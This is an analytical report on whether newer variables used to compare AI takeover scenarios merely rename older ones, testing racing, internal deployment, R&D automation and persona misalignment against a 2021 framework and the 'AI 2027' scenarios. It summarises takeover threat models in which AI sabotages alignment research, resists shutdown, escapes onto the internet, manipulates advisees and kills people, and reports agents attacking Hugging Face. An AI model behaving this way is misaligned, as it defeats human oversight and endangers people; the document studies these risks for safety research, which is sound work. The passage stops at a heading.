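# Are the newer variables in AI takeover scenarios new, or older ones renamed?

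## The claim and three ways to test it

An AI takeover scenario is a story in which AI systems with goals people would not endorse come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. In some, humanity dies out soon after a breakthrough. In others, people hand over decisions one at a time, so nobody can point to the moment when they lost control. Researchers and forecasters write these scenarios to make a general worry specific enough to argue about.

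A full scenario has hundreds of details, and most don't affect how it ends. Writers therefore compare scenarios by variables, the features on which they can differ. A 2021 framework used only three variables to distinguish seven prominent scenarios. Variables show where two authors disagree, and they let a reader change one assumption while keeping the rest of the story. They also help with policy, because a safeguard that works whether AI improves quickly or slowly is more reliable than one that works only if progress is slow.

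Since about 2024, writers have also compared scenarios by internal deployment, racing, automated AI research and misaligned personas. Some readers suspect that these are the older variables under newer names.

### Four older variables and four newer ones

The older variables all appear in writing up to 2021. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Competitive pressure is the incentive to develop or deploy risky AI to avoid falling behind. Visibility is how much people outside a project can learn about its capabilities, uses and failures. The origin of misalignment is the part of training that produces an AI system's unwanted goals or behaviour. Writers usually distinguish outer misalignment, where the training objective rewards the wrong thing, from inner misalignment, where the system learns a goal other than the training objective.

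Each newer variable may repeat an older one. R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The older version is likely takeoff speed, because the standard explanation for a fast takeoff has long been AI that improves AI. Racing means developers or states hurrying to reach a level of AI capability before their rivals, which sounds a lot like competitive pressure with a specific goal. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. Outsiders see little of this use, so the term may just name a common kind of low visibility. Persona misalignment is harmful behaviour caused by a language model taking on a bad character learned from its training data. This looks like another answer to the old question of where in training misalignment starts.

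The redescription claim is that each of the four newer variables restates an older one. If so, describing a scenario with all eight variables gives no more information than describing it with the four older ones, and the longer list only makes scenarios harder to compare.

### Who says the additions are old

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes a version of the claim about two prominent texts from the same year, the detailed scenario "AI 2027" by Kokotajlo and colleagues and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. El Louadi writes that both rest on an argument that I. J. Good began in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2014. According to this argument, an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence, which is lethal if it has the wrong goals. He thinks the argument survives because it distracts the public from surveillance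 and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

The computer scientist Cal Newport is blunter in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He describes the idea that models will program better versions of themselves as a "warmed-over" trope that Silicon Valley futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

Neither writer goes through the variables one at a time, and they establish a narrower point than the redescription claim. A chain lists the stages that a story has to pass through. Any story that ends in takeover by a superintelligence must include AI becoming superintelligent, so two such stories will share a chain whatever else they have in common. Variables record how the stages differ from one story to the next. El Louadi makes a good case that the stages are old, but this doesn't show that the variables are old too.

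Newport himself uses one of the newer variables, racing, to explain an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newport argues that many people at OpenAI believe humanity's fate rests on winning a race to superintelligence, and that people who believe this worry less about damage along the way. He also considers a commercial motive, OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public, but gives it less weight. He could not weigh the two against each other if racing were only another name for competitive pressure.

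El Louadi also argues that the evidence is against the chain, but parts of that argument are now out of date. He found no autonomous agency in current systems, a finding that is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack. Newport attributes the attack to a company that removed restrictions and contained its experiment poorly. That may well be right, but the company's carelessness does not make the agents less autonomous.

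El Louadi's second premise was that the curve of loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, had no bend. He calculated that curve from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth improvement, rather than plotting measured losses, so it could hardly have bent. Progress on measures of what models can do had already sped up before he wrote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, on an index that combines many benchmarks. However, in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four metrics shows no acceleration, perhaps because it comes from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Loss itself began to fall faster in 2026.

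El Louadi also saw diminishing returns. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But gains on an exam scored out of 100 eventually shrink as scores near the maximum. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. El Louadi's remaining premise, that people conceived every major architecture of 2023 to 2025, has held up better. Models now do a growing share of AI research, but developments in 2026 did not clearly overturn it.

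None of this settles whether the variables are new, since what has come true may be an old idea. If AI systems are now speeding up AI research, Good deserves some credit for anticipating it, but it remains open whether a forecaster can learn anything from "R&D automation" that they could not learn from "takeoff speed".

### The case that something was missing

Other writers think the older vocabulary had gaps. Sarma and colleagues consider the degree to which AI accelerates AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. On this view, R&D automation gives early notice, whereas observers can measure takeoff speed only once takeoff has begun. The RAND report suggests that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. It adds that the laboratories can track this figure far better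 than outsiders working from indirect signals. R&D automation is therefore related to visibility as well as to speed, so the pairs above may be too simple.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports a search for a usable definition of losing control of AI. The search found no satisfactory definition in the AI literature and no definitive one in defence, aviation or the nuclear sector, so the paper proposes its own taxonomy. According to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, its analysis concentrates on permissions, affordances (roughly, what the system is in a position to do) and deployment context, rather than on what goes on inside the model. Internal deployment is one such context.

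A different complaint is that the older variables were too coarse. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that debates about fast takeoff often treat it as a single mechanism when it is a conjunction of conditions. High intelligence has to yield enough knowledge, and that knowledge has to turn quickly into control over something dangerous. The paper sketches three routes through these conditions. A system might get past a narrow authorisation boundary to equipment that can already cause a catastrophe. It might win decisive leverage by purely digital means, where every step is fast. Or it might need a physical invention, in which case slow validation in the real world blocks the fast route however intelligent the system is. Since two people who say "fast takeoff" may have different routes in mind, this is an argument for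 splitting an older variable rather than adding a new one.

### Three tests

Psychologists have argued about this kind of question for a century. The jangle fallacy is mistaking two names for one thing as names for two things. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate it with "grit" and "conscientiousness", two labels for a trait that questionnaires can measure with the same statement, "I finish whatever I begin". The jingle fallacy is the reverse, mistaking two things for one because they share a name. Their example is "orderliness", which labels both a measure containing "I do unexpected things" and another containing "I can never find anything". The redescription claim is that writers on AI takeover commit the jangle fallacy, while the complaint about "fast takeoff" is that the term involves the jingle fallacy.

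The scale of the problem in psychology suggests that the accusation should be taken seriously. Wulff and Mata cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs in one database of psychological tests, most of them rarely used. But Hartman (2026) warns in *Beyond redundancy* that researchers who look only for redundancy will merge constructs that differ. He also complains that new labels face little pressure to show that they improve "prediction, explanation, or intervention" over existing frameworks.

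This report uses three tests to judge whether a variable is new or an older one renamed. The tests draw on psychology and the philosophy of causation, but they are the report's own and not an established method in the study of AI risk.

A newer variable fails the description test if the values of the older variables already fix its value. It passes if two possible scenarios can agree on all the older variables and still differ on the newer one. This is so easy to satisfy that even the day of the week on which the takeover begins would pass. The result also depends on how broadly people define the older variables. Someone who stretches "takeoff speed" to mean everything about how AI improves can make R&D automation fail by definition, so the definitions have to stay fixed from the start.

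The prediction test asks for more. A newer variable passes if knowing it changes the estimated outcome for someone who already knows the older variables. Let Y be the outcome, such as takeover within ten years. Then N adds nothing about Y, given O, if

P(Y | O, N) = P(Y | O).

The left side is the probability of the outcome for someone who knows both O and N, and the right side is the probability for someone who knows only O. If the two are equal for every combination of values that can occur, N fails. Any variable that fails the description test also fails this one, because someone who already knows O learns nothing new from N. A variable that passes has what psychologists call incremental validity, which means that it improves predictions of an outcome beyond what existing measures allow.

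A newer variable passes the intervention test if it points to an action that the older variables would not have suggested. The test comes mainly from the philosopher James Woodward's work on which variables belong in causal explanations. His *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) discusses a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, it is true that the scarlet colour caused the peck, but "red" is the better variable, because "scarlet" leaves out that the bird would also have pecked at crimson. "Internal deployment" might be too narrow in the same way. If what matters is that outsiders cannot see how a system behaves, a law aimed only at internal use will miss public products whose behaviour is also hidden from them.

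A variable can also be too coarse. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* treats total cholesterol, the standard example, as a poor choice of cause because an instruction to change it is ambiguous. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* explains that studies that alter cholesterol through diet can therefore contradict each other, and that the contradiction goes away once researchers treat LDL and HDL as separate variables. "Reduce competitive pressure" could be ambiguous in the same way. A government might do it by letting companies agree to slow down together or by signing a treaty with a rival state. If those two actions affect the risk differently, competitive pressure needs to be split into more than one variable.

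Woodward's work also shows why the prediction and intervention tests can give different results. He calls a detailed variable conditionally irrelevant if changing it makes no further difference to the effect while the coarser variables are held fixed. For the pressure of a gas, the exact motions of the molecules hardly matter once the temperature is set. This condition resembles the equation above, but *Downward Causation and Levels* stresses that it concerns what would happen if someone intervened, which cannot be inferred from probabilities alone. Woodward adds that a variable must be able to take several values. A held-constant variable, one that could vary but has the same value in every scenario in a set, cannot explain why those scenarios end differently, however much it matters in the world.

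### A worked example

Suppose the risk of takeover is 30% where visibility is low and 10% where it is high, and that 80% of internal uses of AI have low visibility, against 20% of public uses. These numbers are invented. The risk from internal use is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, and the risk from public use is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%, so internal use looks nearly twice as dangerous. But internal deployment fails the prediction test, because for someone who already knows the visibility of a particular use, learning that it is internal doesn't change the estimated risk. At low visibility, for example, the risk is 30% whether the use is internal or public.

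Different figures can produce the same 26% and 14% but lead to the opposite conclusion. For example, the risk from internal use could be 28% at low visibility and 18% at high visibility, while the risk from public use could be 22% at low visibility and 12% at high visibility.

| | Risk at low visibility | Risk at high visibility | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use adds nothing: internal | 30% | 10% | 26% |
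| Internal use adds nothing: public | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Internal use adds something: internal | 28% | 18% | 26% |
| Internal use adds something: public | 22% | 12% | 14% |

In the lower half of the table, internal use adds six percentage points at both levels of visibility. One possible explanation is that a system inside a laboratory can reach the computers that train its successor. The overall gap of 26% against 14% is the same in both halves, so it alone cannot show that internal deployment is a variable worth having.

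A variable that fails the prediction test can still matter for policy. In the earlier figures, internal use adds nothing to the prediction. If keeping a system in-house is what hides it from outsiders, then moving it into public use would lower the risk from 26% to 14% by making it visible. But if secretive companies prefer to work in-house and would hide a public system just as well, moving it would achieve nothing. The table is the same in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by knowing what causes what.

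*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that a redundant variable can appear to add something when the older variable is hard to measure. For example, swimming pool deaths and ice cream sales both rise in hot weather, and in the paper's simulated data their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt only reduces it to 0.33, so ice cream sales still seem to be linked to deaths independently of heat. This spurious link appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulation runs. A larger sample makes the error more likely because it increases confidence in the wrong answer.

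The same thing happens in the version of the invented figures where internal use adds no risk, if analysts judge visibility correctly only four times in five. Nearly all the internal uses they label "low visibility" really are, while half of the public uses with that label are mislabelled. Among uses labelled low, the risk is therefore about 29% for internal ones and 20% for public ones. Among uses labelled high, the figures are 20% and 11%. Internal deployment appears to add about nine points of risk even though it adds none. Visibility is especially vulnerable to this problem, because low visibility means that people do not know what is going on.

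### No takeover to check against

No AI takeover has occurred, so nobody can fill in such a table with real figures for how often one follows from high or low visibility. The prediction test has to use proxies, mainly incidents, forecasts and expert judgement, and each has a weakness that matters for this question.

Incidents and experiments are the most concrete evidence. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that would help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of its quality, not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade doesn't cover newer ones. No study scored high on external validity, meaning how well results carry over to real use, and they doubt that responsible researchers could ever reach a high score for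 the most dangerous properties. They also warn that the most severe incidents may escape detection. This weakens the prediction test, because visibility is one of the variables under test and a record of known incidents leaves out those nobody could see.

Forecasts cover the outcome itself, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts, so we can't check anyone's record. They also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about risk, and that the wording of a question can move an estimated date by 10 to 15 years.

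Researchers can at least ask experts questions in the same form as the equation. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how a trajectory would change under different circumstances. A researcher could describe a scenario by its four older variables, ask an expert for the probability of takeover, then reveal whether the AI system was in internal use and ask again. If the probability changes, the expert thinks internal deployment adds information beyond the older variables. The expert may be wrong, or may have read the word "visibility" more loosely than the researcher meant.

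## The 2021 framework and what it already contained

The 2021 framework, which has seven scenarios, provides a record of the older variables before the newer ones appeared. Two researchers built it because they could not tell how the existing takeover scenarios related to each other or what each one assumed. One of them then wrote a follow-up on the social and technical conditions each scenario depends on. If the newer variables are older ones renamed, they should appear in these two texts in some form.

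### Three variables, seven scenarios

The framework separates its scenarios by speed, number and alignment. Speed is whether AI capabilities jump far faster than past progress would suggest. Number is whether one AI system takes over or many do. Alignment covers which unwanted goals the systems pursue and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. Speed and alignment roughly match takeoff speed and the origin of misalignment. Number has no counterpart among the four older variables. It also doesn't measure racing, because it counts AI systems rather than developers.

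| Scenario | Speed | AI systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Sudden jump | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
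| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

"Brain in a box" is the story most people remember from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, a single system in a world much like today's rapidly becomes superintelligent through an intelligence explosion, and then nobody can stop it.

In "What failure looks like, part 1", by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems improve gradually and take on work such as policing, logistics and running companies. Their training rewards what is easy to measure, such as a fall in reported crime, rather than what people want, such as a fall in actual crime. There is no single moment when humanity loses control, and people may survive.

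"Soft takeoff" starts similarly but has one winner. A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for complete world domination. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that such a lead doesn't require a sudden jump. In the framework's version, one AI buys more hardware and invests in improving itself until it can defeat all opposition.

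Three rows of the table are identical, but the framework still distinguishes those scenarios by their degree of outer misalignment, which depends on how well the measurements used in training capture what people care about. In Christiano's first scenario they capture a lot, so the world goes on looking fairly good. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story" the measurements are easier to manipulate. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue it never earned, and eventually AI systems seize the sensors and kill or disempower everyone who might interfere. In "Production Web", by the researcher Andrew Critch, the systems simply maximise output and use up the water and oxygen that people need.

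These differences of degree affect the predictions. With worse measurements, humans lose control sooner and see more warning shots, the small or medium accidents that reveal misalignment before a catastrophe. Competitive pressure then has to be stronger to explain why nobody stops. So three variables are enough for seven scenarios only because one of them has more than two values. Adding a value to an older variable can sometimes cover a new case, and this complicates comparisons less than adding a new variable.

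### More variables, and what they were for

The framework lists six further variables that it doesn't need for telling the seven scenarios apart:

- agency, meaning how far the AI systems pursue large-scale goals and carry out long-term plans on their own
- generality, or how wide their abilities are
- competitive pressures
- the irreversibility mechanism, meaning when and how the takeover becomes impossible to undo
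- how similar the AI systems are to each other
- whether they cooperate or fight.

The follow-up examines four characteristics, three of which it added to the framework's list. Crucial decisions are the specific human choices that lead to a takeover. Takeover capabilities are the abilities that AI systems use to carry it out. "Hackability" is how far developers can correct misaligned behaviour with piecemeal fixes. The fourth characteristic, competitive pressures, was already on the list.

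It added them because slow scenarios need to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years while accidents accumulate. The explanation is usually strong competitive pressure. Fast scenarios need less of it, because an AI that becomes unstoppable within days leaves nobody time to react. But they need more capable AI, because the system starts with almost nothing, while in slow scenarios people have already handed over factories, money and drones. A reader who knows a scenario's speed can therefore make a fair guess at the other variables, though speed doesn't determine them.

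Hackability is most dangerous at intermediate levels. If piecemeal fixes always work, there is no catastrophe. If they never work, early accidents that nobody can fix may persuade governments to slow development down. But if fixes work only on weak systems, people gain confidence and hand over more power before the fixes stop working on stronger ones. Two slow scenarios with the same competitive pressure and the same kind of misalignment could therefore end differently because their hackability differs. If this reasoning is right, hackability passes the prediction test, and at least one of the terms already being added in 2021 was useful.

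### Looking for the newer variables

The 2021 framework already names racing, giving an international "race dynamic" as an example of competitive pressure. In the follow-up's table, "race dynamic" is the whole entry under competitive pressures for the soft-takeoff scenario. This is good evidence for the claim that the newer variables are older ones renamed.

But the two texts use competitive pressure to explain different things. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, a race may explain why a developer built the system and neglected safety. Pressure to keep deploying it hardly matters, because the takeover follows so quickly. "What failure looks like, part 1" has to explain why companies go on deploying AI for years, and the main reason is that it makes money. The follow-up's list of causes is broader still, including companies that use their wealth to weaken regulation, and misbehaviour that is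 too slow or too well hidden for anyone to notice. Neither has much to do with falling behind a rival. Competitive pressure may be a composite, with racing as one of its parts.

R&D automation also appears, but as an event in the plot. The soft-takeoff AI improves itself, and the brain in a box goes through an intelligence explosion. Neither text compares scenarios by how much AI research the AI systems do at a given stage. An earlier essay by the follow-up's author comes closer, because it treats R&D automation as a quantity that rises over time. It reproduces a diagram from *Superintelligence* that marks a "crossover", the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI. The essay argues that AI will speed up research a little before it speeds it up a lot, so progress should accelerate well before AI reaches human level.

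R&D automation was also distinct from takeoff speed by 2018. Kaj Sotala's table of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists an intelligence explosion as one of three ways a single AI could take off. Another is a hardware overhang, a stock of spare computing power that a new AI could use at once. So someone who knows only that a takeoff was fast doesn't know whether AIs doing AI research caused it. R&D automation therefore passes the description test, even though the idea is old.

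Visibility isn't on either list, and only parts of it appear in the framework. One is warning shots. Another is "invisible misalignment", which the follow-up includes among the reasons for strong competitive pressure. A third appears in "Flash economy", where the breakthroughs have to leak or their developers have to share them, since otherwise one group would keep the lead. The first two mostly concern whether anyone can tell that a system is misbehaving, and its developer may not be able to tell either. What outsiders can learn about a project is a different question, because a company can know about a failure and not disclose it. Anyone who says that internal deployment just restates visibility is therefore comparing it with a variable that this framework had not yet separated out.

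Neither text mentions persona misalignment, in which a system learns a bad character from human writing. Both describe inner misalignment as a system acquiring a goal either by chance in training or because the goal, such as gaining influence, helps it score well. Persona misalignment fits neither description, and the experiments that drew attention to it came later. It could still be a new value of the old alignment variable, which already covered degrees of outer misalignment.

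### Variables that stayed the same

Agency and generality are on the framework's list, but they are held constant across the seven scenarios, which all involve highly agentic, generally capable AI. The two researchers included these variables only for completeness.

The two researchers thought takeover by non-agentic AI implausible, because such systems are worse than humans at planning, but they asked for more scenarios about AI that is agentic but narrow. Generality began to vary with the follow-up, which included a scenario where a system not much more capable than its rivals wins through one exceptional skill, such as manipulation or hacking.

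The place of deployment may have been another such variable. It is constant in the four gradual scenarios with many AI systems, because the systems spread across society and get much of their power from doing so. It varies across the full set of seven, since the brain in a box stays in a laboratory until it escapes or somebody releases it. But that scenario also differs from the gradual ones in speed, so comparing them doesn't show whether place or speed made the difference.

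The set would need a scenario in which progress is gradual and the decisive system stays in-house to separate them. Soft takeoff comes closest. In the follow-up's version, a government or research group concentrates its research effort and builds a strong lead. In later comments defending his essay, Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could hoard its innovations to lengthen its lead. Neither text specifies whether the project's best AI is also available to the public.

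Some readers were already considering how AI might be used inside the laboratory. One commented on the earlier essay that a research group might have a promising new AI improve itself before selling it, because "they can just do it internally" and avoid marketing and product design. In the discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, another reader doubted that training and deployment would be separate phases, with the system doing nothing of consequence during the first and no longer changing during the second. The reader's example was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go and continues to be trained while people use it.

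Sotala had gone further in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), because he was interested in how an AI gets free. He was answering the common argument that AI is safe as long as its developers keep it contained. The AI might escape, he wrote, but people might also release it. A company could do so for profit or because its competitors had released theirs. Researchers might think confinement is wrong or believe the system is safe. A person who is dying or losing a war might release it even if the chance that it would save them was small. The 2018 version adds criminals and terrorists.

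An AI could also gain control while still confined. Once it has a record of good advice, people may stop checking its recommendations, and following them becomes the best way to avoid blame. In one of Sotala's 2018 scenarios, Google lets a strategic adviser AI guide its product launches. The AI nudges the company towards increasingly questionable actions, and code it wrote secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power, with the AI effectively in charge.

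This is internal deployment, since only the developer uses the system. Sotala's table had a place for it years before the term became common, but under "ways for the AI to achieve autonomy", not under visibility. In his scenario, the sabotage is hidden, but the company's power grows openly and society is too weak to stop it. If internal deployment restates an older variable, autonomy is at least as good a candidate as visibility.

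### When a variable makes no difference

The two researchers found it unclear whether the distinction between inner and outer misalignment, one of the older variables, has any practical effect on how a brain-in-a-box takeover unfolds. In both cases the AI seeks influence and can seize control, and what it does afterwards hardly matters to the people who have lost control. They suggested one possible exception. An outer-misaligned AI is more likely to have a goal that people can understand, such as maximising production, so people might be able to bargain with it early on by threatening that goal.

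In the gradual scenarios, the distinction matters. An outer-misaligned system has to keep things looking good by its own measurements, which takes more sophistication than making sure that humans can't take back control. An inner-misaligned system only has to do the latter, so it can act against humans earlier. The origin of misalignment therefore passes the prediction test when takeoff is gradual, though it nearly fails when takeoff is sudden. The newer variables should also be tested separately in each kind of scenario, because a variable that adds nothing in one may add a lot in another.

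Variables can also be useful for inventing scenarios. The follow-up contains four new scenarios, made by changing the values of its four characteristics. In "Compounding Disasters", competitive pressure is very high, people make very bad decisions and hackability is very low. For example, an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. Each disaster weakens society, until a takeover succeeds with less capable AI than most of the other slow scenarios require.

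The description of this scenario is inconsistent, because it starts from very low hackability but later allows that alignment might be easy to fix and that nobody tries. If nobody tries, it matters little whether a fix would have worked, so hackability no longer plays a part in the scenario. The exercise still produced a scenario that was not among the original seven. None of the three tests measures this benefit, which has to be weighed against the number of combinations that extra variables create.

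### The dispute before the framework

Before language models became central to the field, people were already arguing about whether its assumptions had changed or only its emphasis. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, thought the assumptions had changed. He wrote that the argument in *Superintelligence* depends on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Without it, a single AI is unlikely to get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and researchers can learn from their mistakes. Weaker systems would probably try to deceive people and fail before a stronger one succeeded.

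Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace no longer assumed the jump but kept misalignment as the source of danger. Others had moved to risks that require neither the jump nor misalignment, such as misuse, war between great powers and competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski complained that these newer arguments were less detailed than the old one, and that it wasn't always clear which of them motivated people.

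One reader replied that the community's boundaries might have moved instead. People who worried mainly about misuse existed in 2010, but they were outside the group. The same reader pointed out that arms races, supposedly a recent concern, depend on developers expecting a sudden gain that rewards whoever gets there first. This is an early version of the claim that racing is takeoff speed renamed, and it is only partly right. Racing depends on the speed developers expect, and they can expect a jump that never comes, so two scenarios with the same takeoff speed can differ in racing.

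Other replies questioned whether gradual progress would be safe. One described decades of worsening accidents in which every response becomes political, with some countries banning research while others accelerate it, hoping smarter systems will help. A newsletter writer doubted that developers would fix misalignment early, because a system can be "aligned enough" to be useful while it is still weak.

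The follow-up gives a different explanation, that the classic arguments were sound in the abstract but people applied them too literally. On this view, sufficiently capable AI probably would make progress very fast, but that doesn't mean the change will be sudden or happen inside one machine. People also applied two other sound ideas too literally. These were the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and instrumental convergence, that a wide range of goals give an AI reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. The newer arguments keep these ideas and add premises about how people will build AI.

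The researcher Ben Garfinkel agreed that the two theses were not false, but he thought they were far from sufficient to establish a high risk and that the premise about sudden growth might be wrong. In an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he argued that counting possible designs, or possible goals, is a poor guide to what engineers will make. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he pointed out, yet nobody expects to fly in one. He also expected gradual progress to expose safety problems while they were still small. He said that many of the newer arguments amounted to "a couple of blog posts".

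Instrumental convergence is still disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Comparing the seven scenarios can't settle this, because most of them assume that the AI systems will seek power. Power-seeking is therefore nearly another variable held constant across the scenarios, and a more consequential one than generality.

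Some of the change in vocabulary may reflect changes in AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how researchers scrutinised and diversified the field's original assumptions after *Superintelligence*, as deep learning gave them a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. This explanation fits persona misalignment best, because persona misalignment depends on how language models learn from text.

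### How much the known scenarios covered

A survey in August 2020 gives some idea of what the best-known scenarios left out. It went to 135 researchers who worked at leading AI safety and governance organisations or independently, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. On average, they gave 16% to the brain-in-a-box story and 18% and 16% to the two parts of "What failure looks like". These three scenarios received about half of the probability. War and misuse together received 26%, and "other" received 25%.

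The respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the brain-in-a-box scenario.

Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. At least a few were variations on the three known takeover stories, so the older variables could probably have described them. It is impossible to say whether the rest needed new variables or just new values of the old ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts more broadly, notes that data on which scenarios experts find most plausible are still lacking.

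## Racing: "AI 2027" and its three-company variant

In the 2021 framework, racing was one example of competitive pressure. Comparing two scenarios that differ in little except how close the race is would be a good test of whether racing is anything more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a pair that nearly meets this condition. One American company has a comfortable lead in the group's best-known scenario, and two rivals are a month behind it in a later variant.

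### Two stories with different leads

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose American competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models to do AI research and keeps the best ones, including Agent-2, for itself. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's work on algorithms. China steals the model in February. By March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better than any human at AI research and has goals that OpenBrain never intended.

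The scenario has two endings, which Eli Lifland summarised on the AXRP podcast, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. If they keep racing, the AI builds successors that share its goals, people hand over more and more decisions, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. If they slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. This works, although the company has too little time to be sure.

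AI Futures Project's variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, changes two main assumptions of "AI 2027". Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, trail OpenBrain by only a month. Agent-4 also resists shutdown, whereas in the slowdown ending of "AI 2027" it does not.

Because the race is close, powerful models are on the market by the middle of 2027. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update its medication software. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI. After the president orders the shutdown, Agent-4 spreads across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. By December the two misaligned AIs have access to enough weapons to threaten a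 war, though they would probably lose it. Instead of fighting, they bargain with Elara-3, the aligned AI that Elaris built. Humanity survives, but the misaligned AIs get three-quarters of space.

### What the older variables miss

| Older variable | "AI 2027" | Three-company variant |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Fast: superhuman coder in March 2027, superintelligence in December | Fast, on the same timeline until a treaty interrupts it |
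| Competitive pressure | High: American rivals 3–9 months behind, China two months behind by August | High: two American rivals one month behind, China over six months behind until it steals a model |
| Visibility | Low: OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house for months | Higher: powerful models on sale by mid-2027, then a fatal accident |
| Origin of misalignment | Training rewards success and can check honesty only in narrow areas | The same |

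The table shows the change in visibility. The hospital deaths are a warning shot, and they make the public and the government react strongly when the evidence against Agent-4 leaks. But competitive pressure is "high" in both columns, so the table doesn't show the difference Veld set out to study unless the entry also gives the size of the lead. The table also leaves out that Agent-4 fights back and that several advanced AIs with different goals now exist.

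The extra companies also give the government a choice, because one of them is a credible alternative to OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, as quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president uses emergency powers to sell most of the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain. In the variant, he instead sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy.

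The two endings of "AI 2027" are even harder to tell apart using the older variables, because both endings share a column. Up to the vote, they have the same speed, pressure, visibility and misaligned model. The incentive to race is also the same, but the endings differ in whether people keep racing. The vote would count as a crucial decision in the 2021 follow-up, so the older literature had a place for it, but not among the four older variables.

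The variant's milder ending is no evidence that a close race is safer, because the two scenarios have serious flaws as a controlled comparison. Besides the two main changes, the variant makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AI persuasion more important. Veld kept the dates fixed because changing too much at once would muddy the analysis, but these five changes already do that. He says Elaris succeeds at alignment partly because there are more companies that might succeed, and partly because he is more optimistic than his colleagues. He also let the final treaty hold because that branch was easier to model. Kokotajlo commented that the sequence of events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic.

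Veld's explanation of what a close race does is more useful than his ending. He thinks it makes each company less willing to slow down, which raises the risk, but also brings powerful models to market sooner, which probably lowers the risk by alerting society. He thinks it also produces a wider variety of AIs, with unclear effects. He gave the unwillingness to slow down little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in "AI 2027", which leaves hardly anything to cut. We can therefore learn little from the variant about the usual worry about racing, that competitors will skimp on safety.

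### The 2013 model of a race

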